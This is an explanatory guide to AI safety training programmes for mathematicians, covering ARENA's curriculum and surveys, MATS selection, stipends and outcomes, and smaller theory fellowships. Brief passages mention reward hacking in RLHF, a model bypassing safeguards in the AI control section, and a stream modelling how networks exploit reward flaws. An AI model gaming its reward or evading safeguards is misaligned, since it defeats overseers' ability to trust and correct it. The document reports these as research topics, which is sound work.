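### ARENA week by week

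ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- or five-week bootcamp at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses several safety organisations and fellowships. ARENA (2026) expected about 30 participants for its ninth run, in October and November. It covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals but pays no stipend.

ARENA applicants fill in a form, take a programming test and have an interview. They need good Python, the programming language most machine-learning researchers use, and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. For its May–June 2026 run, ARENA received 571 applications in less than two weeks. It gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, so it accepted 5 or 6 per cent.

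**Neural-network basics.** In this optional week, participants learn PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, and write their own version of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss (the network's error) to work out how to change the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2. For the input 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 5, so the squared error is 1. The derivative of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2, and the derivative of the output with respect to w is 3, so the derivative of the error with respect to w is 2 × 3 = 6. If the program reduces w by a hundredth of that, to 1.94, the output becomes 5.82 and the error falls to 0.67. A mathematician will find the calculus easy but may still spend hours fixing programming mistakes, such as an array with its dimensions in the wrong order.

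**Transformers and interpretability.** A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. Participants build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. Its central operation, attention, lets each word collect information from earlier words. The network computes a weight for each earlier word by taking inner products between vectors, exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For two words with inner products of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

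Participants then try to find out how a trained model does a task. Given "When Ann and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave the bag to", a good model continues with "Ann". If Ann gives the bag instead, it continues with "Bob". Participants run the model on both sentences and copy the activity of one component from the second run into the first. If this makes the model more likely to predict "Bob", that component helps determine the answer. Participants can also study induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. After a text has mentioned Löb's theorem once, these heads help the model predict "theorem" the next time it reaches "Löb's".

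In **reinforcement learning**, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Q-learning, one of the methods participants have built, the program estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for the best next action. If an action earns 1 point, the best next action is worth 5, and the discount is 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A network that had estimated 4 would adjust its weights to bring the estimate closer to 5.5.

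Participants later apply reinforcement learning to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Building this makes it easy to see an important safety problem, which is that a model can learn to get high scores without doing what people wanted.

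In the part on evaluations, participants design a multiple-choice test, use a language model to help write the questions, and run the test with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build agents, which are language models that can use tools and act in several steps. An optional part covers AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to bypass them.

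The last week is for a project, often a replication of a published result, and careers advice. Most earlier days have a lecture and then pair programming, with teaching assistants nearby. The pace is fast, and some people in the summer group finished only about half of the interpretability material.

### ARENA's surveys

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and on the last day. In the two 2026 runs with published results, participants rated their skill from 1 to 10 and estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material alone.

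| Topic | Jan–Feb, 29 people: skill | Weeks alone | May–June, 26 people: skill | Weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network basics | 6.2 → 8.7 | 1.6 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 → 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 1.6 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 |

By these estimates, four weeks of teaching replace more than nine weeks of studying alone. The saving is smallest for evaluations, where some participants found the exercises less polished and wanted more help with baselines and statistical significance. One participant in the summer group thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

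The ratings are self-assessments rather than test scores, and participants gave them at the end of five weeks they had mostly enjoyed. A significant minority of the summer group also thought they had underestimated themselves at the start, which makes their gains look larger than they were.

The surveys show less impressive results for careers. ARENA called the summer group's outcomes an "exceptional return", but the six of its 26 people who had full-time AI safety jobs lined up had all received their offers before the bootcamp began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because of their time at ARENA. In the winter group, four people were in a hiring process, one as a result of the bootcamp. So on the last day, three of the 55 people in the two groups were in a hiring process because they had attended. Many others were applying or planning to, and some may have found jobs since.

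ARENA is also much more expensive than a course. Open Philanthropy gave it £817,200 (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). If that paid for the next three runs, which had 84 participants in total, each place cost nearly £10,000.

### A topologist with little Python

A topologist with a doctorate who has written only a few short programs could manage BlueDot's technical course straight away. It requires no programming, only a basic idea of how language models work, which BlueDot's free two-hour introduction covers. After six weeks the topologist could explain the main approaches to safety and say which ones looked promising. That is useful in an interview, but thousands of people have taken a BlueDot course, so listing it on a CV won't make an applicant stand out.

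A project would be better evidence. The topologist could program the two small losses from singular learning theory, a² + b² and a²b², and estimate their learning coefficients numerically. The correct answers are known, so the topologist could easily see when the method went wrong. They could then try a small network whose coefficient nobody has worked out. A write-up explaining when to distrust the estimates would use the topologist's training and show some experimental sense.

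ARENA would probably reject the topologist at the programming test, but its whole curriculum is online, and people studying alone can join a Slack group. The summer group estimated that learning everything without help would take about ten weeks. They had already passed the test, so the topologist would probably need longer. It makes sense to practise Python and finish the neural-network basics before applying. ARENA does admit academics. In the summer group, 12 of the 26 people had a doctorate or were working towards one, in fields that included neuroscience and particle physics.

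AI systems can now write most of this code, and participants have asked ARENA to teach more about working with them. Learning to program by hand is still worthwhile, because someone who can't read the code will not notice when an AI agent has run the wrong experiment. But a mathematician who wants to work only on agent foundations could reasonably skip ARENA.

After the bootcamp, the topologist would have working code, a one-week project and friends in the field. They would still lack experience of choosing a research question and pursuing it for months, and a reference from a mentor who had watched them do it. A fellowship such as MATS can provide both, and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found seven people who had moved directly between ARENA and MATS.

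### University reading groups

Students can often find a free introduction on campus. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week reading group in which about ten people meet weekly with two experienced members over dinner, with no work between meetings. Anyone can apply, even without any background, but MIT students have priority. MIT AI Alignment also helps run a bootcamp that uses ARENA's curriculum and requires only comfort with Python and introductory linear algebra.

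A mathematics department without such a group could start one. BlueDot Impact (2026) lets others run independent versions of its courses, and the readings are free online. In August 2026, Dillan's *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum* advertised two online groups that would cover the course in five days, an hour a day. A group of mathematicians could read more critically than a general group, but they would need someone from the field to visit occasionally and tell them which papers were out of date.

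### Recruiting by track record

All these routes rely on people applying, and many of the best mathematicians will never hear of them. For a workshop called Praxis, organisers instead used a decade of competition results to identify the best competitive debaters and invited them directly. The guests did some reading, spent two days with speakers from AI safety, and then got individual help with applications if they were interested.

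One advocate of this approach asks whether it could work for mathematicians. The advocate would invite people with proven careers to a workshop, offer career-transition grants to those who want to switch, and then introduce them to employers or possible co-founders. The workshop would cover many kinds of safety work and leave out the field's internal disputes, on the theory that motivated guests will learn about them later.

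Mathematicians would be easy to find, because their papers and prizes are public. But prizewinners are mostly people who are good at proving theorems, and AI systems are taking over that work. Organisers would do better to look for people who write good definitions, supervise students well or have changed fields successfully. They would need advice from other mathematicians, because lists of papers and prizes don't show those qualities.

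People who replied to the proposal had other doubts. One thought that the difficulty of getting in might be useful because it selects for committed people, although it also excludes people with families. The same person worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. They expected the most benefit from ideas spreading among the guests' colleagues, which could matter a lot in mathematics, where a respected professor can influence a whole department.

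Praxis has no published career outcomes. BlueDot tried a similar format, though not for champions, when it brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days from 31 August 2026. According to BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, they read primary sources, debated positions the organisers assigned, and drafted career plans. Anyone who repeats this with mathematicians should check a year later how many participants changed what they work on.

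### More applicants for the same supervisors

If AI safety has too few senior people to supervise its juniors, introductory courses could make things worse because they produce more people who want the same fellowships. Thomas-Walters makes the related point that when an alumnus gets a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, the programme has changed who does the work without adding to it.

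BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and argues for 100,000 by 2030. If every senior researcher supervised three juniors, a field of 100,000 researchers would need 25,000 seniors, more than ten times BlueDot's estimate for the whole field. Courses for beginners can't produce that many senior researchers in four years.

The usual defence is that a course lets people check whether the work suits them without using much time. A BlueDot group takes 12 hours of an expert's time over six meetings, or about an hour and a half per participant. Suppose a fellowship mentor spends two hours a week with each fellow for 12 weeks, or 24 hours. The course would then save as much expert time as it used if one participant in 16 discovered they didn't want to do this work and left a fellowship place for someone who did.

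The surveys contain few signs of this, though it is plausible. ARENA asked the summer group how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them, and the average rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Only one of the 26 did not plan to work in it, and that person had chosen the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. This is unsurprising, because ARENA selects people who are likely to stay. BlueDot's admissions also favour committed people, since Ang tells applicants to ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months. People who are unsure may get more from a reading group, or from trying the online material for a weekend.

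The objection is much weaker for professors. A new graduate who takes a course will need supervision for years, while a professor who already knows how to run a research group might supervise others within a year or two. BlueDot and ARENA could therefore ease the shortage by recruiting more professors, but few can spend five weeks in London during term.

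## MATS, a mentored research fellowship

A MATS fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with an established AI safety researcher, and about three-quarters of fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS had 631 alumni by August 2026. BlueDot estimates that the whole field has about 2,000 people, so MATS alumni make up a large part of the field if most of them still work in it.

### From five people to three cohorts a year

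MATS began in late 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. The name then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. According to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant spent the last part of the trial explaining more clearly, and extending, an earlier piece of alignment research from Hubinger's list.

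Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, was one of the five participants. He had a doctorate in physics and had led a student group in Australia. He told Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the organisers had picked all five from the Cambridge course that became BlueDot. Kidd advised the organisers on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to help with the next round. The original organisers soon left, and Kidd has led MATS with Christian Smith ever since.

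The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2025*), and MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. That would lower the number of fellows per mentor from more than four to 1.2. Some projects have several mentors, so the attention each fellow gets may not have grown in proportion, but MATS has clearly been good at finding people willing to supervise. In 2026 MATS also added an autumn cohort, bringing the total to three a year.

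Kidd chose the mentors for the second round himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same Berkeley office. He later came to think this was an arbitrary way to decide what dozens of newcomers would work on. MATS now asks about 30 experts to review mentor applicants, who numbered 275 for a recent summer. It accepts the top tenth and rejects roughly the bottom 40 per cent. For the rest, it considers what earlier fellows thought of them and whether their research would fill a gap.

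Kidd originally modelled this panel on the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted about its own grants. Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd denied this, saying that Coefficient trusts MATS to choose and that other funders have been pickier. Even so, the same small circle of experts has influenced what research gets funded and what newcomers learn to do.

### Getting in

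Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, and policy and governance. Each track contains streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors.

Applicants for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 wrote two long answers, named two referees, and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took tests of research taste and technical skill, including three to five hours of coding. Theory applicants skipped these tests and went straight to choosing streams, each of which sets its own questions. Mentors interviewed the applicants who interested them, often gave them a work test, and ranked them. Applicants also ranked the streams, and MATS used both sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

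Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, selects applicants separately. They do a research task that takes about ten hours. For summer 2026 he planned to take about 32 of them into a five-week online trial and keep about eight for the main programme.

In summer 2026 AI models did much of the early sifting, although MATS forbids applicants to use one to write any part of an application. The models graded each empirical applicant, and MATS combined the grades like this:

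score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of technical execution, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent, so mathematics counted for only 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

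Suppose an algebraist gets 9 out of 10 for research, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The research grade is multiplied by 0.6 because of its limited relevance, which brings the total to 5.4. An engineer with directly relevant research gets 6, 8, 8, 5 and 7 in the same categories, for a total of 6.6. The algebraist falls behind mainly because of the reduction for relevance, not weak programming. Without the reduction, the algebraist would score 7.2, and with adjacent experience 6.5, almost the same as the engineer. Under this formula, one small, relevant project could help a mathematician more than months of programming practice. MATS has since changed some of its tests.

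Among applicants who reached the mentors, those interested in theory received offers about as often as those in the empirical track. Offers went to 36 of 229 in the theory group (16 per cent) and 107 of 638 in the empirical group (17 per cent). Many applicants chose both tracks, so the two groups overlap.

Applications for the next cohort, which runs from 1 June to 20 August 2027, open on 17 December 2026 (MATS).

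### The research weeks

The fellowship is full-time, at 40 hours a week, and takes place mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* allows 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with other serious commitments. A professor might qualify, unless they need a J-1 visa to come to the United States.

How fellows get a project depends on the mentor. In the stream run by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before beginning the main work in the second week. Some other mentors assign a direction in advance. Around the middle of the programme, fellows write a research plan explaining what danger the project addresses, how the results could reduce it and what they will produce. At the end, they present a poster at a symposium.

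Mentors give each fellow at least an hour a week, and some give much more. They also differ in what they help with. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's *Autumn 2026* offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging.

Research managers, who are MATS employees, do much of the remaining supervision. They meet most fellows weekly, help them plan, notice when a project has stalled and keep the mentor informed. They may also help with a conference submission or job application. According to MATS, they include a former actuary, a former American diplomat and a man who spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. A good manager lets a mentor spend the weekly hour on questions that only an expert can answer, which is useful because the field has so few experts.

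Fellows may benefit even more from their peers than from their mentors. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 72 per cent said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. The least helpful mentors generally had very little time or little experience of mentoring, which is a reason to be cautious about adding mentors quickly.

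MATS tells people to reconsider applying if they mainly want a structured curriculum, a credential, or narrow tasks with well-defined answers. Some mathematicians will fall into the last group.

### The extension and the money

Fellows who want to continue can apply for an extension of six to twelve months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's written work, and accepts about 80 per cent of applicants. It calculates that extensions account for about 60 per cent of all the time fellows spend in the programme, so a realistic plan for a break from a job or doctorate would allow nine months or more. Fellows can work remotely during the extension if their mentor agrees.

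| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August | 28 September to 4 December | 19 January to 10 April |
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $15,000 | $5,000 a month | $19,200 |
| Compute budget | $12,000 | $8,000 a month | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 in technical streams |
| Places | 120 | No figure announced | No figure announced |

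The compute budget pays for things like renting chips and running AI models. MATS also covers travel, housing, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. During the extension, it pays $7,680 a month.

The MATS stipend for Winter 2027 is $1,600 a week, up from $1,250 in Summer 2026. This works out at $40 an hour, the rate MATS paid until the winter of 2023–24, when it cut the stipend to $30 an hour because alumni had said they would have come for less. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have come for nothing. But they had all managed to attend, and someone with a family or a mortgage might answer differently.

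### The Residency for experienced researchers

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency for people who already have a substantial body of research. It lasts six months to two years and pays between $155,000 and $285,000, well below what Anthropic offers its residents but about two to three times the rate of the Winter 2027 stipend. Residents choose their own research agenda and must spend at least a third of their time in an office in Berkeley, London or Washington.

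The Residency has three versions. Bridge is for researchers from neighbouring fields who need time to build up work in AI safety. Anchor is a two-year staff post for people who would otherwise consider a doctorate or postdoctoral position. Incubation is for people founding an organisation or a new line of research.

Bridge suits mathematicians best. MATS mentions established academics considering a sabbatical and recent PhDs who want an alternative to an ordinary postdoctoral position. Applicants submit a CV, one work sample, two references and short written answers. A good theorem would count as evidence of research ability, but the applicant would still have to explain how they would apply that ability to AI safety.

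The residency has up to 30 places a year, and the first residents start in early 2027. If each resident later supervised three juniors, a full year's intake would supervise 90 people, fewer than MATS admits in a single summer. The next application window opens in March 2027.

### The theory track

Mentors in the theory track want mathematical maturity, clear writing about abstract ideas, and the ability to work with little direction. Besides mathematicians, MATS has had strong candidates from the more theoretical sides of computer science, physics, philosophy and economics. Their degrees mattered less than evidence that they could do hard formal work, ideally something a mentor could read. Fellows should finish with a paper, a report or a formal result, but MATS expects many of them to keep improving it afterwards.

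The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate a network's rare behaviour from its internal mechanism, and its stream is an obvious choice for a pure mathematician. Applicants need a strong mathematical background and an interest in ARC's research. Fellows work in ARC's office in Berkeley. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. Most fellows work on several projects, so one failed conjecture need not ruin the whole summer.

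Abram Demski's stream is about when one reasoning system can justifiably trust another, and it involves even less machine learning. He meets each fellow for one hour a week and the group for two, and they settle on a topic by the second week.

Other streams are more experimental. Simplex, an organisation founded by MATS alumni, studies what language models represent internally as they predict text. If a source produces words according to which of three hidden states it is in, a perfect predictor would keep a probability for each state and revise all three after every word. The probabilities add up to 1, so each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle. Simplex found that networks trained only to predict the next word contain this kind of geometry in their internal activity. Its fellows can contribute mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering, but Simplex wants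 them to have significant research or engineering experience, such as a doctorate in any field.

Another stream uses statistical physics and nonlinear dynamics to build simplified models of training, including how a network learns to exploit flaws in its reward. A third develops proof systems for AI outputs, such as the one used by the model that proved its greatest common divisors were correct. Its papers often pair a theorem with an experiment on a large commercial model or a tiny one.

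MATS says that machine learning experience is helpful but not required, which is believable for theoretical research. One former fellow told MATS that without the programme they would probably have spent more time learning to code, which would have been no use for their work at ARC but might have been useful later. Choosing theory may limit a mathematician's job options, because most of the employers described above want people who can run experiments.

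### Two alumni and their mathematics

Rich, listed by his first name on MATS's staff page, took a master's degree in mathematical and theoretical physics at Oxford and began a doctorate at Imperial College London. Four months in, he discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours, and in early 2018 he left to become a software engineer. He took the course now run by BlueDot in 2024 and the ML4Good bootcamp in 2025, then joined MATS that summer. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, mentored him on a project about monitoring AI systems without looking inside them. He stayed for the extension and is now a research manager at MATS in London.

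His path took more than seven years, most of them in ordinary software jobs, and his eventual research relied more on engineering than on physics. His colleague Robyn studied computer science and pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo. She became a research manager without having been a fellow, after designing AI evaluations at the nonprofit MITRE and taking BlueDot's technical course.

Other fellows have used a good deal of pure mathematics. Bilal Chughtai, from the 2022 cohort, worked with Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda on how small networks learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the rotations of a square. They found that the networks use representation theory, which turns each element into a matrix so that combining two elements becomes multiplying their matrices.

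To combine a rotation of 90 degrees followed by one of 180 degrees, the network multiplies the two matrices. It then in effect undoes each possible answer in turn and scores the remaining rotation by its trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero. Undoing the correct answer, 270 degrees, leaves a rotation of zero degrees, so that answer scores 2. Answers of 0 and 180 degrees score 0, and 90 degrees scores −2.

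Researchers wanted to know whether different networks learn the same thing, because they could then reuse an explanation of one network for others. The networks consistently used this algorithm, but they varied in which representations they relied on and the order in which they learned them.

### What the 80 per cent figure means

MATS said in 2025 that 80 per cent of alumni who had finished before that year were working in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent had co-founded an active start-up in the field. It has since put the share working in AI safety or security at 75 per cent, for alumni who finished before 2026. The fall may only mean that recent alumni have had less time to find work, but it could also reflect a harder job market for juniors. The announcements don't define what counts as working in AI safety.

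MATS's 2024 study surveyed people from the first four cohorts, who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Together the two groups make up 78 per cent, close to the advertised figure, but fewer than half of the respondents were employed in the field. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years.

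Only one of the 72 alumni was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni from the same cohorts reported doing such work in September 2024, too late for MATS to include them in its figures.

The low response rate matters because people with good news are more likely to answer a survey from a programme they enjoyed. A response rate of 46 per cent implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. The true share working in the field could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 85 were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed from the survey alone. Alumni's employers are usually public, and MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up each person separately. If the later figure of 80 per cent comes from that work, it avoids most of this problem.

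### What would have happened without MATS

A donor can't work out what the programme achieved from its placement rate alone, even if the rate is accurate. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 go on to work in AI safety. If 60 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship added 20 people. Those 20 are its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it.

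The cost of adding one person to the field depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered it anyway. The stipend and a $24,000 compute budget for a Winter 2027 fellow come to $43,200, so 100 fellows would cost $4.32 million before housing and staff. If 80 of them entered the field, that would be $54,000 per entrant. If 60 of those 80 would have entered anyway, the cost per additional person would be $216,000, and if 75 would have, it would be $864,000.

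Many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field anyway, because MATS selects people who are likely to succeed. Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for "the best people" rather than those for whom it can make the largest difference. He wants fellows who will quickly become research leaders and can then supervise others. This is a sensible response to the shortage of supervisors, but it means that MATS's placement rate would be high even if the programme taught nothing. Kidd says it is hard to see what would have happened without the programme.

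A head count also leaves out some benefits. Someone who would have entered the field in two years may enter now, and do better work after a year with a good mentor.

The 2024 study tried to measure some of this by asking alumni whether, and how, MATS had helped with each job or publication. Among those who had got past a first interview for a job, 8 per cent said MATS had not contributed to their progress. The rest mentioned benefits such as better research skills (49 per cent) and credentials that employers recognise (38 per cent). Of all respondents, 78 per cent said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

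That last figure is less impressive than it sounds because it combines two very different answers. Respondents who chose "possibly" committed themselves to almost nothing. Even if a particular paper would not have existed without MATS, its author might have written another one elsewhere. The options also confused people. An alumnus who had organised two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment gave three answers that can't all be true. They said that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had brought them forward by less than six months, and that it had brought them forward by more than six months.

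When asked whether MATS had done any harm, most people in the study said no. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, another said leaving for a while had slightly strained relations with their doctoral supervisor, and a third came away feeling they didn't belong in the field.

The published results contain no estimate of how many respondents would have entered AI safety without MATS, which is the figure needed for the example of 100 fellows. The nearest evidence comes from the winter 2023–24 cohort, whom MATS asked what they might otherwise have done that winter. Fellows could choose several answers. Of these fellows, 24 per cent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent chose working at a technology company on something else. So at least about a quarter might have done alignment research anyway, although plans for one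 winter are weak evidence about a whole career.

When a later survey, in 2025, asked how MATS had helped, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may do little for the field if it only decides which of two good candidates gets a job. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

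The alumni who founded organisations may be the best evidence that MATS makes a difference. Hobbhahn, an alumnus, says that Apollo Research almost certainly would not exist without it. Other alumni founded Timaeus and Theorem, and MATS also lists Resolution as founded by alumni. One new organisation can employ dozens of people, so even if MATS caused only a few of the more than 30 initiatives it lists, those could matter more than all the individual placements. However, founders are the alumni MATS is most likely to quote, and some might have met their co-founders elsewhere.

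MATS has the records to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, as Thomas-Walters suggests. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list after at least one stream had ranked them. Suppose that in 2028, 80 per cent of 63 narrowly admitted fellows were working in the field, compared with 65 per cent of those on the waiting list. The difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. Some people on the list will also have joined other fellowships, and for them the comparison would measure the advantage of MATS over those fellowships.

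The Residency's application form already includes a short question about what the applicant will do if MATS turns them down. Applicants answer it before they know the result, so hindsight and gratitude can't affect what they write. MATS could later compare the rejected applicants' answers with what they did.

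## Programmes made for mathematicians, from students to professors

General AI safety fellowships offer some mathematical projects, but probably not many. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that four programmes had advertised and labelled each with its research themes. The programmes were MATS; SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time remote projects; Pivotal, a fellowship in London; and AI Safety Camp, whose teams work mostly online. Garg had spent months applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should learn to do.

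A project's theme is a poor guide to how much mathematics it needs. In interpretability, for example, one fellow might prove a theorem about when the directions inside a network are unique, while another might spend the whole summer running experiments on a large model.

Two other figures suggest that mathematical projects are a minority. Applicants interested in theory received 29 per cent of MATS's offers for summer 2026, and some of them may have joined experimental projects. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) runs MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), a fellowship for students and people early in their careers. When it invited Oxford mathematics students to apply, it picked out five of its more than 20 projects as especially interesting to them.

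Those five use quite serious mathematics. In one, fellows use category theory to model how agents reason about each other and how the reasoning of small agents combines into that of a group. Another uses multilinear algebra to break a network's weights into simpler parts, without recording the network's activity. A third studies scalable oversight using algebraic laws that a computer has already checked in Lean, so the researchers know for certain which statements are equivalent.

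MARS could suit someone who isn't ready for MATS. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* groups it with ARENA and SPAR, one level below MATS, though its author concedes that the placements are partly guesswork. The MARS invitation to Oxford students promised a week together in Oxford in July, but did not mention a stipend or what earlier participants did next.

Four other recent programmes are mainly for people with mathematical training. They are the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*, a fellowship at the research group Dovetail, the *Research Residency 2026* from PIBBSS and Iliad, and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*.

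| Programme | For | When | Where | Pay or fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields Institute course | Graduate students | September to December 2026, three hours a week | Toronto or Zoom | Free at sponsoring and affiliated universities, otherwise C$500 |
| Dovetail fellowship | Undergraduates to postdocs living in the UK | 10 weeks, summer 2026 | Remote | £30 an hour |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | Researchers at doctoral or postdoctoral level and above | 6 weeks, January to February 2026 | London | $6,000 to $15,000 |
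| Sydney Mathematical Research Institute focus period | Research mathematicians | 6 weeks, November to December 2025 | Sydney | None listed |

### Starting as a student

The course at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, has a University of Toronto course code, so a doctoral student at the university can try AI safety without taking leave or explaining a gap to their supervisor. The course has no formal prerequisites.

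Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the university, covers ten topics in ten weeks. The topics include forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, the theory of deep learning, the geometry of a network's internal activity, scalable oversight, and the game theory of agents that can read each other's code. The last two weeks are for project presentations. The whole grade depends on the project, in which students should aim to contribute something new to the field.

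The project is a lot to ask of students after about three hours on each topic. The course has up to 60 places and only six hours of class for presentations. Sixty separate projects would get six minutes each, though some people will audit the course or work together. The course ends on 9 December 2026, and nobody knows yet how many projects will turn into research. The number of students still working on theirs in summer 2027 will be a better sign of that than the grades.

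Dovetail offers something closer to a first research job. It works on agent foundations with a grant from ARIA, the British funder behind Safeguarded AI. In the summer of 2026, two of its researchers planned to lead about four to six fellows on problems that involve no machine learning as such but draw on probability, measure theory, information theory and dynamical systems. Many of the problems concern world models, which are an agent's internal representations of its surroundings, used to make decisions. Some problems are stated precisely from the start, while others require the fellow to find the right definitions first.

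Dovetail accepts undergraduates who are ready for graduate-level mathematics, and also wants postdocs looking for a way into AI safety. After two interviews, applicants spend six to ten hours writing a research proposal, for which Dovetail pays £200. The proposal seems a better test than the timed programming exercise from which MATS learned so little about its fellows, because most of the job is turning vague ideas into mathematical problems. Full-time fellows earn £12,000 over the ten weeks, and people with other commitments can work half the hours.

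Dovetail's ten-week fellowship leaves little time for research. Dovetail finds that people need roughly six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, and that big results seem to take longer than the whole fellowship. So fellows promise only a write-up, and any extension depends on funding. The group expects to meet two to five times a week, which requires a lot of supervision. Dovetail's call for applicants has no information about the careers of earlier fellows, so outsiders can't judge from it whether this much supervision is worthwhile.

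### Researchers who bring their own field

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, began with the idea that people who study intelligence in nature and society might notice things that AI researchers miss. The old name stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021), Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, explains a $305,000 grant for a new 10-to-12-week summer fellowship. Mentors would choose the projects, and fellows would bring expertise from outside AI, such as evolutionary biology.

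The PIBBSS fellowship is not only for mathematicians, but it supports more theoretical research than MATS does. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by one of its donors, argues that the fellowship mainly supports basic research. In the donor's view, some of these projects will probably come to nothing, but they could prove essential if alignment is much harder than the donor expects. The donor estimates that about half of the technical research at MATS is basic. The donor preferred the MATS mixture as an overall strategy, but thought the applied work already being done at MATS and the AI labs strengthened the case for PIBBSS. One mentor for the summer 2026 fellowship required experience of proving original theorems.

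PIBBSS ran a fellowship from June to September 2024. In their published account, the organisers say that several early-to-mid-career researchers moved into AI safety and that more senior fellows produced more complete research. One mentor rated a piece of work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). However, the organisers were judging their own programme, and we can't tell from "several" what share of fellows moved into the field.

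Independent data add little. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* includes 31 PIBBSS alumni, of whom eight (26 per cent) did another fellowship, five of them before PIBBSS. The rate across all nine programmes is 21 per cent, but in a group this small the difference is only one or two people. These figures also don't measure how many alumni found jobs.

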